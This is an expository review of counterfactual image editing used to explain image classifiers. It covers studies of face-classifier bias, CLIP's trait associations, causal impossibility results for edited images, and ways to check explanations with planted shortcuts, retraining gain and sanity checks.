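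The generator is a more serious problem. It was trained on mostly white faces, so it produced mostly white faces from random codes. It had also learned the correlations in those photographs, so when Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened a man's hair, the edit often added a beard. They think the added beards may be why longer hair did not raise the error rate for men. The annotators had rated beards, so the regression could adjust for them.

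Balakrishnan and colleagues had not rated earrings, and noticed afterwards that their method tended to add them when it made a dark-skinned face look female. A classifier could use the earrings to recognise dark-skinned women, which would lower its error rate for that group. If dark skin raised the error rate for women by five percentage points and earrings lowered it by five, the experiment would show no effect of skin colour. Their finding that skin colour has a negligible effect is therefore less secure than their finding that hair length affects the error rate for women. They recommend rating earrings in future experiments and correcting for them, but this would not correct for other attributes that the method changes without anyone noticing.

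The conclusion is also limited to two research classifiers. The commercial systems misclassified roughly a fifth to a third of the darker-skinned women in the benchmark, and that harm is the same whether the cause was skin or hair. The transects are relevant to how to repair a system. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) also describes the earlier work on gender classification as suggesting that hairstyle is a main issue.

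### CLIP's associations with faces

Later studies applied the same approach to larger sets of faces. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) generated 100 starting faces and turned each into six, one for every combination of two genders and three racial groups. They varied each face's age, expression, lighting and pose. Nine people rated each image for properties such as age, expression and skin type, and the ratings followed the intended changes. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used 18,000 faces of this kind, a set they call CausalFace, to study CLIP.

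They measured how closely CLIP's embedding of a face matches descriptions such as "a photo of a friendly person":

Δcos = cos(face, "a photo of a friendly person") − cos(face, "a photo of a person")

The subtraction is necessary because the similarity to the neutral description already differs between groups. The adjectives came from psychological research on how people judge strangers and covered traits such as warmth and competence.

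Smiling changed these scores more than age did, and the effects of lighting and age did not differ significantly (p = 0.06). As a face went from a frown to a smile, its similarity to positive descriptions rose. Lighting and pose mostly moved the scores for positive and negative descriptions up or down together, so they seem to affect how strongly CLIP associates a face with any trait, rather than which traits it ranks highest. The largest differences were between individual faces in the same group.

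The effect of smiling varied by group. Images of unsmiling Black women had the lowest similarity to words for competence, and images of Black women with the broadest smiles had the highest. For one set of negative traits, including dishonesty, smiling lowered the score for men but raised it for Asian and Black women.

Hausladen and colleagues compared these results with two standard collections of real photographs, containing 38,744 and 14,630 images. In CausalFace, the competence score of Black women fell steadily with age, but this trend was far less clear in the photographs. The researchers argue that uncontrolled smiles, lighting and poses obscured it. That is plausible given how much smiling affects the scores, but the trend could also be specific to the generated faces. Six summary measures of bias were similar for the generated and real images, which is reassuring about the generated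 images overall, but these measures do not test the age trend.

Comparisons between groups need more caution than comparisons between expressions. Liang and colleagues found directions using race and gender labels from a trained classifier, which Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided. The CausalFace annotators did not rate hair length or makeup, so a difference between "women" and "men" in the dataset may come from either. Hausladen and colleagues also found small differences in brightness between the groups and did not correct for them. A smile edit changes the expression on the same face, so these group differences cannot explain its average effect within a group, although the edit may also change other features.

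### The edited picture and the size of the step

Even an edit that changes only the intended feature can mislead if the resulting image is very different from those the classifier is normally used on. A classifier may behave erratically on a face with pupils twice the natural size, and we would learn little from its response about how it uses pupil size in ordinary photographs. Ratings of how fake the images look are a partial check. A better check is to find real photographs with similar values of the feature and see whether the classifier's scores for them fall in the same range as its scores for the edited images.

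The size of an edit also affects how important a feature looks. Suppose a classifier's score rises by 0.10 for each standard deviation of hair length and by 0.04 for each standard deviation of eyebrow thickness. Thickening eyebrows by five standard deviations then raises the score by 0.20, twice as much as lengthening hair by one, even though hair length has 2.5 times the effect per standard deviation. To compare features, a researcher should divide each effect by the measured change in the feature, or choose changes that are equally common in real pictures.

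Equal steps in latent space may not change different attributes by equal amounts. Denton and colleagues scaled all their directions to length 1, but a step of that length might alter makeup a great deal and hair colour only slightly. Hausladen and colleagues compared pairs of images that differed by at least 1.1 on the scales for age and smiling, a threshold they chose so that the change was visible. Their finding that smiling matters more than age therefore applies to the ranges of smiles and ages in CausalFace.

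The reason for comparing an edited photograph with its unedited reconstruction x̂ is that the total change in the score has two parts:

f(x′) − f(x) = [f(x′) − f(x̂)] + [f(x̂) − f(x)]

Suppose the classifier gives the photograph 0.90, its reconstruction 0.75 and the edited picture 0.70. The score has fallen by 0.20, but 0.15 of this comes from the reconstruction and only 0.05 from the edit. EncDec-CaCE compares an original image with a decoded one, whereas Dec-CaCE compares two decoded images. This difference may be why EncDec-CaCE did so badly on the bars, where it estimated effects of 0.58 and 0.39 as 0.30 and 0.04. Goyal and colleagues do not explain the shortfall, and the two methods gave similar results on coloured digits.

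StylEx reduces the score change caused by reconstruction by training its generator to preserve the classifier's output. A simpler remedy is to subtract the reconstruction's score, f(x̂), from the edited image's score, but this is not always enough. If the reconstruction has smoothed away the fine lines that an age classifier uses, editing the hair may have a larger or smaller effect than it would on the photograph. A reconstruction that changes the score substantially is therefore a poor starting point, even if subtraction removes the change.

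### Interactions and averages

The equations in the makeup example assumed that each feature adds a fixed amount to the score. If the effect of one feature depends on another, this is wrong. With clean edits for features a and b, the test uses four pictures:

I = f(x_ab) − f(x_a) − f(x_b) + f(x)

This is the same calculation as the earlier test of whether two edits combine in an image, but here f is the classifier's score. Suppose a gender classifier's logit for "female" is 0 for a face with neither long hair nor a beard, 1.0 with only long hair, −2.0 with only a beard, and −1.9 with both. Then I = −1.9 − 1.0 + 2.0 + 0 = −0.9. The effect of long hair therefore depends on whether the face has a beard: it raises the logit by 1.0 without one and by only 0.1 with one.

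The interaction I also depends on whether it is computed from logits or probabilities. If two features each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0, the four logits are 0, 2, 2 and 4, and I is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, which give I = −0.28 because the probability has little room left to rise after the first edit. Researchers should therefore look for interactions in the logits, unless their question is about the probabilities themselves.

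Balakrishnan and colleagues found that age and gender interacted. The difference in error rates between women and men was fairly constant for adults but not for children, teenagers or older people, and one of the classifiers often labelled young boys as female, so they left children and teenagers out of the main analysis. If they had included these groups in a model without interactions, the gender coefficient would have mixed different effects and described neither children nor adults.

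Effects on individual pictures can also cancel in the average. If an edit raises the score by 0.4 on half the faces and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half, its average effect is zero, although the classifier responds strongly to every face. In CausalFace, the score for the negative traits first fell and then rose for white women as the smile widened, so an average over all the women could hide part of the effect of smiling.

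A feature can shift a classifier's score in the same direction for everyone without changing the average error rate. Suppose short hair makes a classifier more likely to answer "male" for everyone, which raises the error rate from 5% to 15% for women and lowers it from 12% to 2% for men. With equal numbers of women and men, the overall rate stays at 8.5%, and a regression on errors that ignored the difference between the two groups could miss the classifier's reliance on hair.

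Denton and colleagues partly addressed this problem by counting separately how often an edit changed "smiling" to "not smiling" and how often it did the reverse. Another option is to average the absolute changes, as ZOOM does, and compare the result with that of an edit that should not matter, such as a slight change to the background.

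## Why an edited image is not what would have happened in the world

A researcher can paint grey hair onto a photograph of a young woman to test how a classifier responds to grey hair, but showing how she would look if she were older requires a different picture. Because age affects hair colour but not gender, she might have grey hair, along with other signs of age, but should still look like a woman.

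An image editor can't learn from photographs alone which features to change. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) reports experiments on a set of celebrity faces in which 71% of the young people were women and 66% of the old people were men. An editor that follows these correlations may turn a woman into a man when it ages her.

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) calls any edit that keeps the identity of the original an "image counterfactual", and an edit derived from a causal model a "causal counterfactual". It compares three rules for setting the other features when one feature changes. The table applies these rules to an image of a young woman without grey hair, edited to make her old. It uses the gender figures above and assumes that 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair.

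| Rule | Gender afterwards | Grey hair afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic: keep all other features fixed | Woman | Never |
| Undirected: draw the other features from the correlations in the data | Man in 66% of cases | In 40% of cases |
| Causal: change only what age affects | Woman | In 25% to 50% of cases |

The causal rule gives a range because the data and the causal graph together do not settle the answer.

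### Structural causal models

A structural causal model states how each variable gets its value:

v = f(pa, u)

Here pa stands for the variable's parents, its direct causes within the model, and u stands for everything outside the model that affects it. The full model consists of these equations and a probability distribution for the u's. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child. Two variables are confounded if their u's are related, for example when the way someone collected a set of photographs links age with gender.

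The model computes a counterfactual for one person in three steps. Suppose a grey-hair score equals 0.01 × age + u, and a 30-year-old has a score of 0.4.

1. Abduction infers the person's u from what we observe: 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.
2. Action sets the age to 70, whatever would normally determine it.
3. Prediction recomputes the score with the same u: 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

Keeping u the same is what makes the answer about this person and not about 70-year-olds in general.

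The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. For grey hair, they are:

- Observation: how many of the old people in the data have grey hair? The answer here is 40%.
- Intervention: how many people would have grey hair if we could make everyone old? This is also 40% if nothing confounds age and hair.
- Counterfactual: would this young person, who has no grey hair, have it if they were old?

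The causal hierarchy theorem states that answers on a lower rung are not enough to work out those on a higher one. A generator trained on photographs has data only from the lowest rung.

### Two impossibility results

Pan and Bareinboim apply this framework to images by treating the image as one more variable, which the labelled features and some unlabelled factors produce together. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) says this kind of model formally separates the causes of the features from the way they combine into an image. The model assumes that each label has finitely many possible values and that the labelled features can always be determined from the image.

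Under these assumptions, Pan and Bareinboim first show that images and their labels almost never determine the counterfactual distribution, which gives the probability of each possible edited image. Even a generator that reproduces the distribution of images and labels perfectly can get the counterfactual distribution wrong, so more training data cannot solve the problem.

Two different causal models can describe the same photographs. In one, age influences hair colour. In the other, a hidden factor determines both, and age has no effect on hair colour. With suitable probabilities, both models produce the same proportions of young and old people with and without grey hair. But making a young person old could turn their hair grey only in the first model.

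A causal graph with an arrow from age to hair, and no hidden factor affecting both, rules out the second model. Pan and Bareinboim also show that, even with this graph, the counterfactual distribution remains undetermined. The graph specifies which variables affect which, but not the functions that connect them.

An edited image can differ from what would have happened partly because some features have no labels. Suppose that in one model a fair coin decides whether each person in the photographs smiles, and that in a second model the coin's result is reversed for old people. In both models, half of the young people and half of the old people smile, but growing older never changes whether a person smiles in the first model and always does in the second. The second model is strange, but it is consistent with the data and with a causal graph that omits smiling. Labelling the smiles and stating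 that age does not affect them would rule it out.

However, labels don't remove the uncertainty about hair. Suppose again that 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair, and that nothing confounds age and hair. Then 40% of today's young people would have grey hair if they were old. Let q be the number of young people, out of 100, who have grey hair now and would also have it if they were old.

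| | Grey if old | Not grey if old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey now | q | 20 − q | 20 |
| Not grey now | 40 − q | 40 + q | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The data fix the totals but not q, because nobody is both young and old in the same photograph. No entry can be negative, so q can be anything from 0 to 20. For a young person without grey hair, the chance of having it if old is

(40 − q) / 80

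which is 25% when q = 20 and 50% when q = 0. If having grey hair when young and having it when old are independent, q = 20 × 0.4 = 8 and the chance is 40%.

Knowledge about hair can narrow the range. The upper limit requires all 20 of the grey-haired young people to lose their grey hair as they age. If we assume that grey hair never regains its colour, then q = 20 and the answer is exactly 25%. That assumption comes from biology, and we could not confirm it from photographs that show each person only once.

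The range also holds only if there is no confounding. If the older people in the photographs were mostly actors who dye their hair, we could not use their 40% to estimate how many of the young people would go grey. With no limit on such differences between the groups, the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### What a causal editor can guarantee

Since an exact answer is not possible, Pan and Bareinboim use a weaker requirement. The user chooses a set of labelled features that matter, called the care set. An editor is counterfactually consistent for that set if it reproduces the distribution of images and labels and its counterfactual probabilities for those features lie within the bounds that the data and the graph allow. They prove that any model of their type that fits the distribution and obeys the graph meets this requirement.

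In the hair example, an editor that adds grey hair in 30% of cases and one that adds it in 45% are both consistent, although at most one can be right. An editor that never changes the hair is inconsistent. If the care set contains only age and gender, the editor must preserve gender but may do anything to the hair. The guarantee doesn't cover unlabelled features such as smiling, and it depends on the user drawing the right graph. A real model also learns from limited data and fits the distribution only approximately.

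Pan and Bareinboim tested their editor, ANCM, on images of coloured digits, some with a bar across the top. They knew the true probabilities because they had written the rules that generated the images. Higher digits were more often red, but only because digit and colour were confounded. Higher digits were also less likely to have a bar, and here the digit did affect the bar. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore leave it red and remove the bar at least 66% of the time. ANCM stayed within the bounds in all four runs. An editor that relied on correlations often changed the colour and seldom removed the bar. CGN, which treats features as independent, kept both the colour and the bar.

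CGN did as well as ANCM at removing the bar from a green 1. The bar affected neither the digit nor its colour, so keeping everything else fixed was also the correct causal edit. Likewise, changing only the hair to grey is causally correct if hair colour has no effect on age or gender, as in Pan and Bareinboim's graph.

In face images, ANCM made people look older without changing their gender, and opened their mouths without making them smile. The evidence consists of printed examples, and nobody knows what the true counterfactual faces would look like.

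A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space* (Pan and Bareinboim, NeurIPS 2025), sets three requirements for a causal edit. The edited feature must take its new value. Features it does not affect must stay the same. Its descendants, the features it affects directly or indirectly, must change with the right probabilities. In the paper's example, a woman stands in a sunny garden and the user asks for rain. Her age and pose should stay the same, but she may now hold an umbrella, which an editor designed to preserve everything else will never add.

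The new method works with Stable Diffusion, a pretrained text-to-image model, without retraining it. It needs labels or prompts only for the edited feature and for enough other features to block the confounding. The method guarantees that unlabelled features stay the same if the edit should not affect them. For some direct effects of the edited feature, it again guarantees that the probability lies within the bounds. This requires a stronger assumption than before, that the image also shows the unlabelled features.

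On digits with bars of different widths, the bounds were only nine percentage points apart. A model trained without labels for bar width stayed within them, as did a model trained with all the labels, but two non-causal methods did not. The results on photographs are again examples printed in the paper. In one, the method moved a shopper from a grocery store to a garden and removed her grocery bag, because in the causal graph the scene affects whether she has one. A user who thinks she would still have the bag needs a different graph.

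### Directions without labels

The GAN methods that search for directions without labels have no causal graph. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that identifying a representation with separate factors from data requires supervision or assumptions about the model and the data.

A rotation shows why. Let z₁ control hair colour and z₂ the width of the face, and draw both independently from a standard normal distribution. Now define

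z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The new coordinates are also independent and normally distributed. A generator that first converts them back to z₁ and z₂ produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. But increasing z₁′ changes hair colour and face width together. We cannot determine from any statistic of the pictures which pair of coordinates is right, even though the underlying factors in this example are independent.

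The training pictures alone therefore can't show that a direction represents "hair colour". That takes something else, such as InterFaceGAN's labels, StyleCLIP's text or StyleSpace's architecture. These directions may still be clean, but the theorem means that a good fit to the training data is no evidence that they are.

### Scoring editors without the right answer

For real photographs, researchers have no true counterfactual to compare an edit with. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, instead test whether an editor obeys rules that any correct counterfactual must obey. Write g(x, a, a′) for the edited version of image x when its features change from a to a′. The three rules are:

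- Composition: if nothing changes, the image stays the same, so g(x, a, a) = x.
- Reversibility: changing the features and then changing them back restores the image, so g(g(x, a, a′), a′, a) = x.
- Effectiveness: the edited image has the features a′.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) explains how to turn these rules into scores. The first two scores use LPIPS, the perceptual distance that StylEx also uses in training. For effectiveness, separate classifiers check whether the target features changed and others, such as the patient's sex, stayed the same.

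An editor can do well on some of the measures and still be useless. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a program that always returns the original image has perfect composition and reversibility, and fails only on effectiveness. The paper describes a trade-off between effectiveness and each of the other two, and concludes that the scores can show which model is best only if one model wins on all three.

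High scores on all the measures would not show that the counterfactual is right. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) states that composition and effectiveness hold in every causal model. They therefore hold both in a model where 25% of the young people without grey hair would have it if they were old and in one where 50% would, so the scores can't distinguish the two models. The paper presents using such scores as a pragmatic choice, because the theory offers no guarantee.

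*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) compares three families of image generators in one framework and adds measures of realism and minimality (whether an edit changes more than it has to). Only artificial data allow a direct test of whether edits follow the correct causal relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues generated coloured digits under four causal graphs and trained a model with each of their three rules on each dataset, 12 models in all. They could score the edits against the known probabilities, which they note is impossible with real medical images.

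Recent editors have improved on these scores considerably. *Causal-Adapter* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds a trainable side module to a frozen text-to-image diffusion model. The user provides the causal graph. For each feature, the system learns an equation of the form

y = f(parents) + u

where u is normally distributed noise. To edit a photograph, it recovers the picture's noise pattern, changes one feature, updates the features that depend on it, and generates the picture again. If the user makes a man older, he may also lose hair.

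The paper reports these reductions in error, the first three of them best cases ("up to"):

| Data | What improved | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, synthetic images | Error in the edited features | 91% |
| ADNI, brain scans | Error in the edited features | 50% |
| ADNI, brain scans | FID (realism) | 87% |
| CelebA, faces | FID (realism) | 81% |
| CelebA, faces | Composition error | 86% |
| ADNI, brain scans | Minimality error | 4% |

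The large gains are in accuracy, realism and reconstruction, and the reported gain in minimality is small. None of these measures tests whether the features that depend on the edited one changed by the right amount for that individual. *Causal-Adapter* gets a single answer because it assumes additive noise, as in the earlier grey-hair score of 0.01 × age + u. Under that assumption, abduction gives one value of u, and prediction gives one new score. If ageing affected some people's hair more than others', the answer could be wrong for an individual even if the equation fitted the data well.

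### Which results limit an explanation of a classifier

Despite Pan and Bareinboim's two impossibility results, a researcher can still measure how a classifier responds to an edit, because the classifier can score both the original and the edited image.

A causal edit can be unsuitable for testing which features a classifier uses. A correct edit of age should change wrinkles and hair together, but a test of whether the classifier relies on wrinkles has to leave the hair unchanged.

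Locatello and colleagues' result is more relevant because it affects the claim that a named feature changed the classifier's score. A direction labelled "grey hair" may also add wrinkles, and researchers cannot rule this out from the generator's training data. But people can rate what changed in the edited pictures, as they did for the face transects. Pan and Bareinboim's smile example is less of a problem here for the same reason. The researcher only needs to know whether the edit changed the smile, not whether ageing would have.

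The impossibility results do apply when the question is about a person. Suppose a classifier adds 1 point to its score for wrinkles and 2 points for grey hair. Painting grey hair onto a young face raises the score by exactly 2. Suppose also that ageing always brings wrinkles and brings grey hair with probability p. If young people without grey hair were old, their scores would be 1 + 2p points higher on average. Since p can be anything from 25% to 50%, the average rise can be anything from 1.5 to 2 points, even though we know exactly how the classifier works. The same uncertainty applies to whether a woman would have received a different decision had she been older.

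## Checking explanations against planted features and human users

Nobody knows in advance which features an ordinary classifier uses, so an explanation can't be checked against a right answer. To get around this, researchers can plant a cue by training a classifier on data in which that cue correlates with the label. They then run the explanation method without giving it any information about the cue and check whether it recovers that cue and no other. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls this the controlled synthetic data check.

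*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) uses FakeMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with random labels in which only the colour of a strip of ten pixels in the corner depends on the label. A classifier can learn to predict the label only from that strip, so an explanation that redraws the digit must be wrong. Most planted-feature tests also include a genuine feature, and the classifier may learn the genuine feature, the planted one or both. The researcher then has to confirm that the classifier uses the planted feature, for example by testing it on images in which that feature indicates the wrong label.

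### One direction or the whole decision normal

DiDAE edits an embedding along one dictionary direction and decodes the result into a picture. In October 2026, Bender and colleagues tested it on three datasets with planted shortcuts. In Square, the label is the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background, which matches the label in 98% of the training pictures. In CelebA-Blond, the label is blond hair, and the shortcut is whether the person is male, which again matches the label in 98% of the pictures. In Camelyon17, the label is whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the shortcut is the hospital it came from, which matches the label in all of the training data.

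The most direct comparison is with a diffusion autoencoder (DAE) that moves each embedding along the decision normal, the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Suppose a classifier scores "blond" as h + s, where h is 1 for blond hair and −1 for dark hair, and s is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The normal is (1, 1), so an edit along it can move a blond woman from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). This lowers the score from 2 to −2 but changes both hair and sex. Changing only the hair gives (−1, 1) and a score of 0, which is on the boundary. That edit shows more clearly what changed, but it may not flip the decision.

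Bender and colleagues also used the edits to repair the classifiers. A teacher, usually a classifier trained without the shortcut, inspects each edit that flipped the decision. If the edit changed the genuine feature, the teacher discards it. If it changed only the shortcut, the edited picture joins the training set with its original label, and the classifier trains further. The result is

Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

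which is the share of the remaining errors that the repair removes. The accuracy is an average over groups, such as blond men and blond women, on balanced test data. A rise from 60% to 80% gives a Gain of 50%.

In the table, a confirmed flip is one that also changes the prediction of a second classifier, trained separately to imitate the first. Diversity measures how differently two edits change the same picture, and sparsity measures how much an edit concentrates on one feature. All figures are percentages.

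| Data | Method | Confirmed flips | Diversity | Sparsity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | DAE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Square | SCE | 92.1 | 73.3 | 84.0 | 90.6 |
| Square | DiDAE | 81.9 | 66.1 | 75.5 | 77.0 |
| CelebA-Blond | DAE | 53.6 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| CelebA-Blond | SCE | 96.5 | 22.8 | 29.5 | 23.4 |
| CelebA-Blond | DiDAE | 58.9 | 71.8 | 61.1 | 35.5 |
| Camelyon17 | DAE | 41.8 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 12.5 |
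| Camelyon17 | SCE | 43.0 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 22.2 |
| Camelyon17 | DiDAE | 58.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 35.0 |

On the faces, DAE flipped nearly as many decisions as DiDAE, but its edits were much less useful for repair. The direction of the edit may not be the only reason, because DAE also differs from DiDAE in training its own encoder and taking a step of fixed size, which could explain why it flipped nothing on Square. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity and sparsity scores for faces are somewhat biased toward DiDAE, because the model that computes them learned from the same hair and sex labels as DiDAE's dictionary. On tissue, DiDAE's diversity was only 7.9%, so its two edits usually changed nearly the same thing.

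The printed examples are also partly selected. Bender and colleagues drew sixteen faces at random and chose four on which DiDAE had flipped the classifier's decision. For the fireboat and lizard experiments below, they picked the before-and-after pairs by eye from the successful flips. But they also print all sixteen faces with every edit attempted using each method. On these, DiDAE almost always changed hair colour or sex as intended, although the decision often stayed the same because the other cue still favoured the original class.

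### Finding the cue among thousands of directions

The face experiment is a weak test of detection because DiDAE's dictionary contained only two directions, fitted to the labels for blond hair and sex. The task is harder in DiDAE's ranking mode, which orders a whole dictionary by how many decisions each direction flips.

Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using only pictures of fireboats that were spraying water and lifeboats that were not. The water jet ranked first among the dictionary's 6,144 directions. According to a linear imitation of the classifier, moving along this direction should have flipped 444 decisions. After decoding, 109 pictures flipped the real classifier's decision, and in 92 of those a second check confirmed that the water-jet coefficient had moved the right way. A direction automatically labeled "hertfordshire" had the second-most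 predicted flips, 309, but only 4 passed both checks, so a ranking based on embeddings alone would have been misleading.

Bender and colleagues had used the dictionary's water-jet direction to select the training pictures for this test, so the dictionary was guaranteed to contain the planted cue. They describe the result as a check of the ranking, not as a discovery. From the ranking, the first author, who decided which directions were shortcuts, marked "hertfordshire" and a firework spray as well as the planted jet.

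Recovery was cleanest in artificial pictures containing several three-digit numbers, where 128 determined the class and 713 was the planted cue. The directions for these two numbers ranked highest among about 1,000, and every other direction scored zero. Another classifier distinguished crocodiles from lizards in NICO++, a set of photographs in which the animals' surroundings served as the cue. Here each edit moved a pair of directions, weakening one concept and strengthening another. The two highest-ranked pairs concerned the animal, and the next three concerned the surroundings. One of those three replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass and left the lizard unchanged.

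| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 74% | 87% | 48.7% |
| Crocodile/lizard | 57% | 64% | 16.3% |
| Fireboat/lifeboat | 95.5% | 98.1% | 58.4% |

For the boats, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on pictures without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with one, as expected if the classifier had relied on the jet. The crocodile and lizard classifier was still poor, with 64% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, its Gain was higher than that of four repair methods that use labels for the shortcut, the best of which reached 10.7%.

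A simpler repair is to delete the shortcut's direction from the embedding and retrain a linear classifier on what remains. This gave a Gain of 53.4% on Square and 22.6% on CelebA-Blond, while retraining the same kind of classifier on counterfactuals gave 84.7% and 70.6%. Bender and colleagues explain that a foundation model spreads a concept over several redundant directions. If so, the effect of an edit along one direction can also understate how much a classifier relies on the concept.

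### The usual scores and their blind spot

Without a planted feature, researchers have to judge the edits by their general properties. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, group these under validity, closeness, realism and diversity, and later work adds sparsity. Researchers usually measure validity by the flip rate, closeness by pixel distances or LPIPS, and realism by FID. Scores for the other two can use the changes in a picture's attributes:

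- Sparsity: 1 minus the average change in the other attributes divided by the largest change. Changes of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.88.
- Diversity: 1 minus the cosine between the attribute changes of two edits. It is 0 if both change the same thing and 1 if the changes are at right angles.

A poor explanation can still score well. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that several common measures favour tiny changes like those in adversarial examples, which are close to the original almost by definition. FID compares sets of pictures, so a generator could score well with realistic pictures unrelated to the originals.

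Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that the field has focused too much on realism and small changes. Revealing a shortcut matters more than producing a realistic image. For a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a clear change to the mouth explains more than faint changes to unrelated pixels. They ask instead for fidelity (the edit follows the main ways in which the classifier's output varies), understandability (it changes few features) and sufficiency (several edits reveal the different features involved). Their method, SCE, searches using a smoother approximation of the classifier and prevents each new edit from repeating an earlier one.

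The test used face photographs with a copyright tag planted in the corner so that the tag went along with smiling. DiME flipped 88.5% of the classifier's decisions, but a second imitation of the classifier confirmed only 12.4% of those flips, and retraining gave a Gain of 3.0%. SCE flipped 94.0%, the second imitation confirmed all of them, and the Gain was 69.6%. The flip rates alone would make the two methods look about equally good. However, the confirmation score may favour SCE, because SCE also uses an imitation of the classifier in its search.

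The choice of second classifier matters when the explanation reveals a shortcut. Väth and colleagues use a committee of other classifiers in place of human judges, and treat an edit as a true counterfactual only if the edited picture belongs to the new class. Suppose a smile classifier relies on a copyright tag. Adding the tag to a picture of a serious person changes the prediction but does not make the person smile, so a committee that ignores tags would reject the edit, even though the edit correctly explains the classifier. A classifier trained to imitate the target is more likely to have learned the same shortcut, and therefore to accept the edit.

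But an imitation may share the original's weaknesses. Bender and colleagues warned in October that their scores for flips, diversity, sparsity and fidelity don't detect an edit with no visible meaning if it also fools the models that compute the scores. Suppose a faint texture makes the target classifier and its imitation label a face "blond", and also moves the attribute model's "blond" coordinate. The edit counts as a confirmed flip and a sparse change, although the hair looks the same. The unnatural textures in SCE's edits of faces may be an example. Hvilshøj and colleagues also concede that an attack might fool the additional classifier used in their score.

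### Why retraining is harder to fool

Gain avoids this problem because it is measured on real photographs with known labels. If the edits add a meaningless texture, retraining can teach the classifier to ignore it, but accuracy on the balanced test set should not improve because real photographs do not contain that texture. If the edits change the background or the person's sex, the classifier learns to ignore a cue that does occur in the test photographs. Bender and colleagues call Gain "immune" to meaningless edits, which is a little strong, since extra training on altered pictures could affect accuracy in other ways.

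Gain also depends on more than the quality of the explanation, because the teacher supplies information about which feature should matter, and a few good edits may be enough to repair a simple classifier. On Square in the October experiments, only 8.0% of DiME's edits produced confirmed flips, yet its Gain was 69.1%. The 2025 paper had reported a Gain of 9.3% for DiME on Square, and Bender and Morik reported 0.0% in January 2026. SCE's Gain stayed between 88.8% and 93.4% in all three papers. The details of the experiments differ, so Gain values can't be reliably compared across papers.

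A more realistic teacher can also reduce the Gain. When the researchers labelled each direction once from a collage of examples, instead of having a classifier judge every edit, the Gain on Square barely changed (80.1% against 79.2%). On CelebA-Blond it fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, because its directions are less clean and one label has to cover all the edits along each direction.

### Random weights, reconstructions and names

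Randomising the target classifier's weights tests whether an explanation depends on the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for heat maps. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and runs the explanation method again. If the method still edited the mouth when applied to a smile classifier with random weights, the edits would come from the generator, not from anything the classifier had learned.

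Väth and colleagues used diffusion models to try to explain seven classifiers, one of which was a network with random weights. This network assigned none of its edited images to the intended class, while most of the trained classifiers assigned 84–99% of theirs. This is unsurprising, because the random network had never learned the classes. Comparing the images themselves would be more revealing, since a second, robust classifier also guided the edits and could have changed the images even if the random network contributed nothing.

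*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* notes that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that random elements in an explanation can improve its score, because they make it differ between runs. Diffusion models start from random noise, so a fair test should use the same noise before and after randomising the weights.

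Another check is to compare each edited picture with an unedited reconstruction. DiDAE's main inversion method stores the noise needed at every step, so decoding with an unchanged embedding restores the picture exactly. But for the boats and lizards, the decoder makes pictures from CLIP's patch vectors, and this last stage is approximate. The ranking compares each edited picture with the original photograph, so errors in the reconstruction may have caused some of the flips.

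People can also describe the changes they see, as StylEx's participants did. Bender and colleagues list a blinded study of unselected edits as future work. The table below gives examples of each check.

| Check | Methods tested |
|---|---|
| Planted feature | ZOOM, UMO, DiME, ACE, FastDiME, SCE, DiDAE |
| Second classifier | DiME, ACE, FastDiME, SCE, DiDAE |
| People name the change | StylEx |
| Random weights | Diffusion guidance of the kind used in DVCE and DiME |
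| Reconstruction separated from the edit | CaCE's two autoencoder versions |

### Do counterfactuals help people find a bias?

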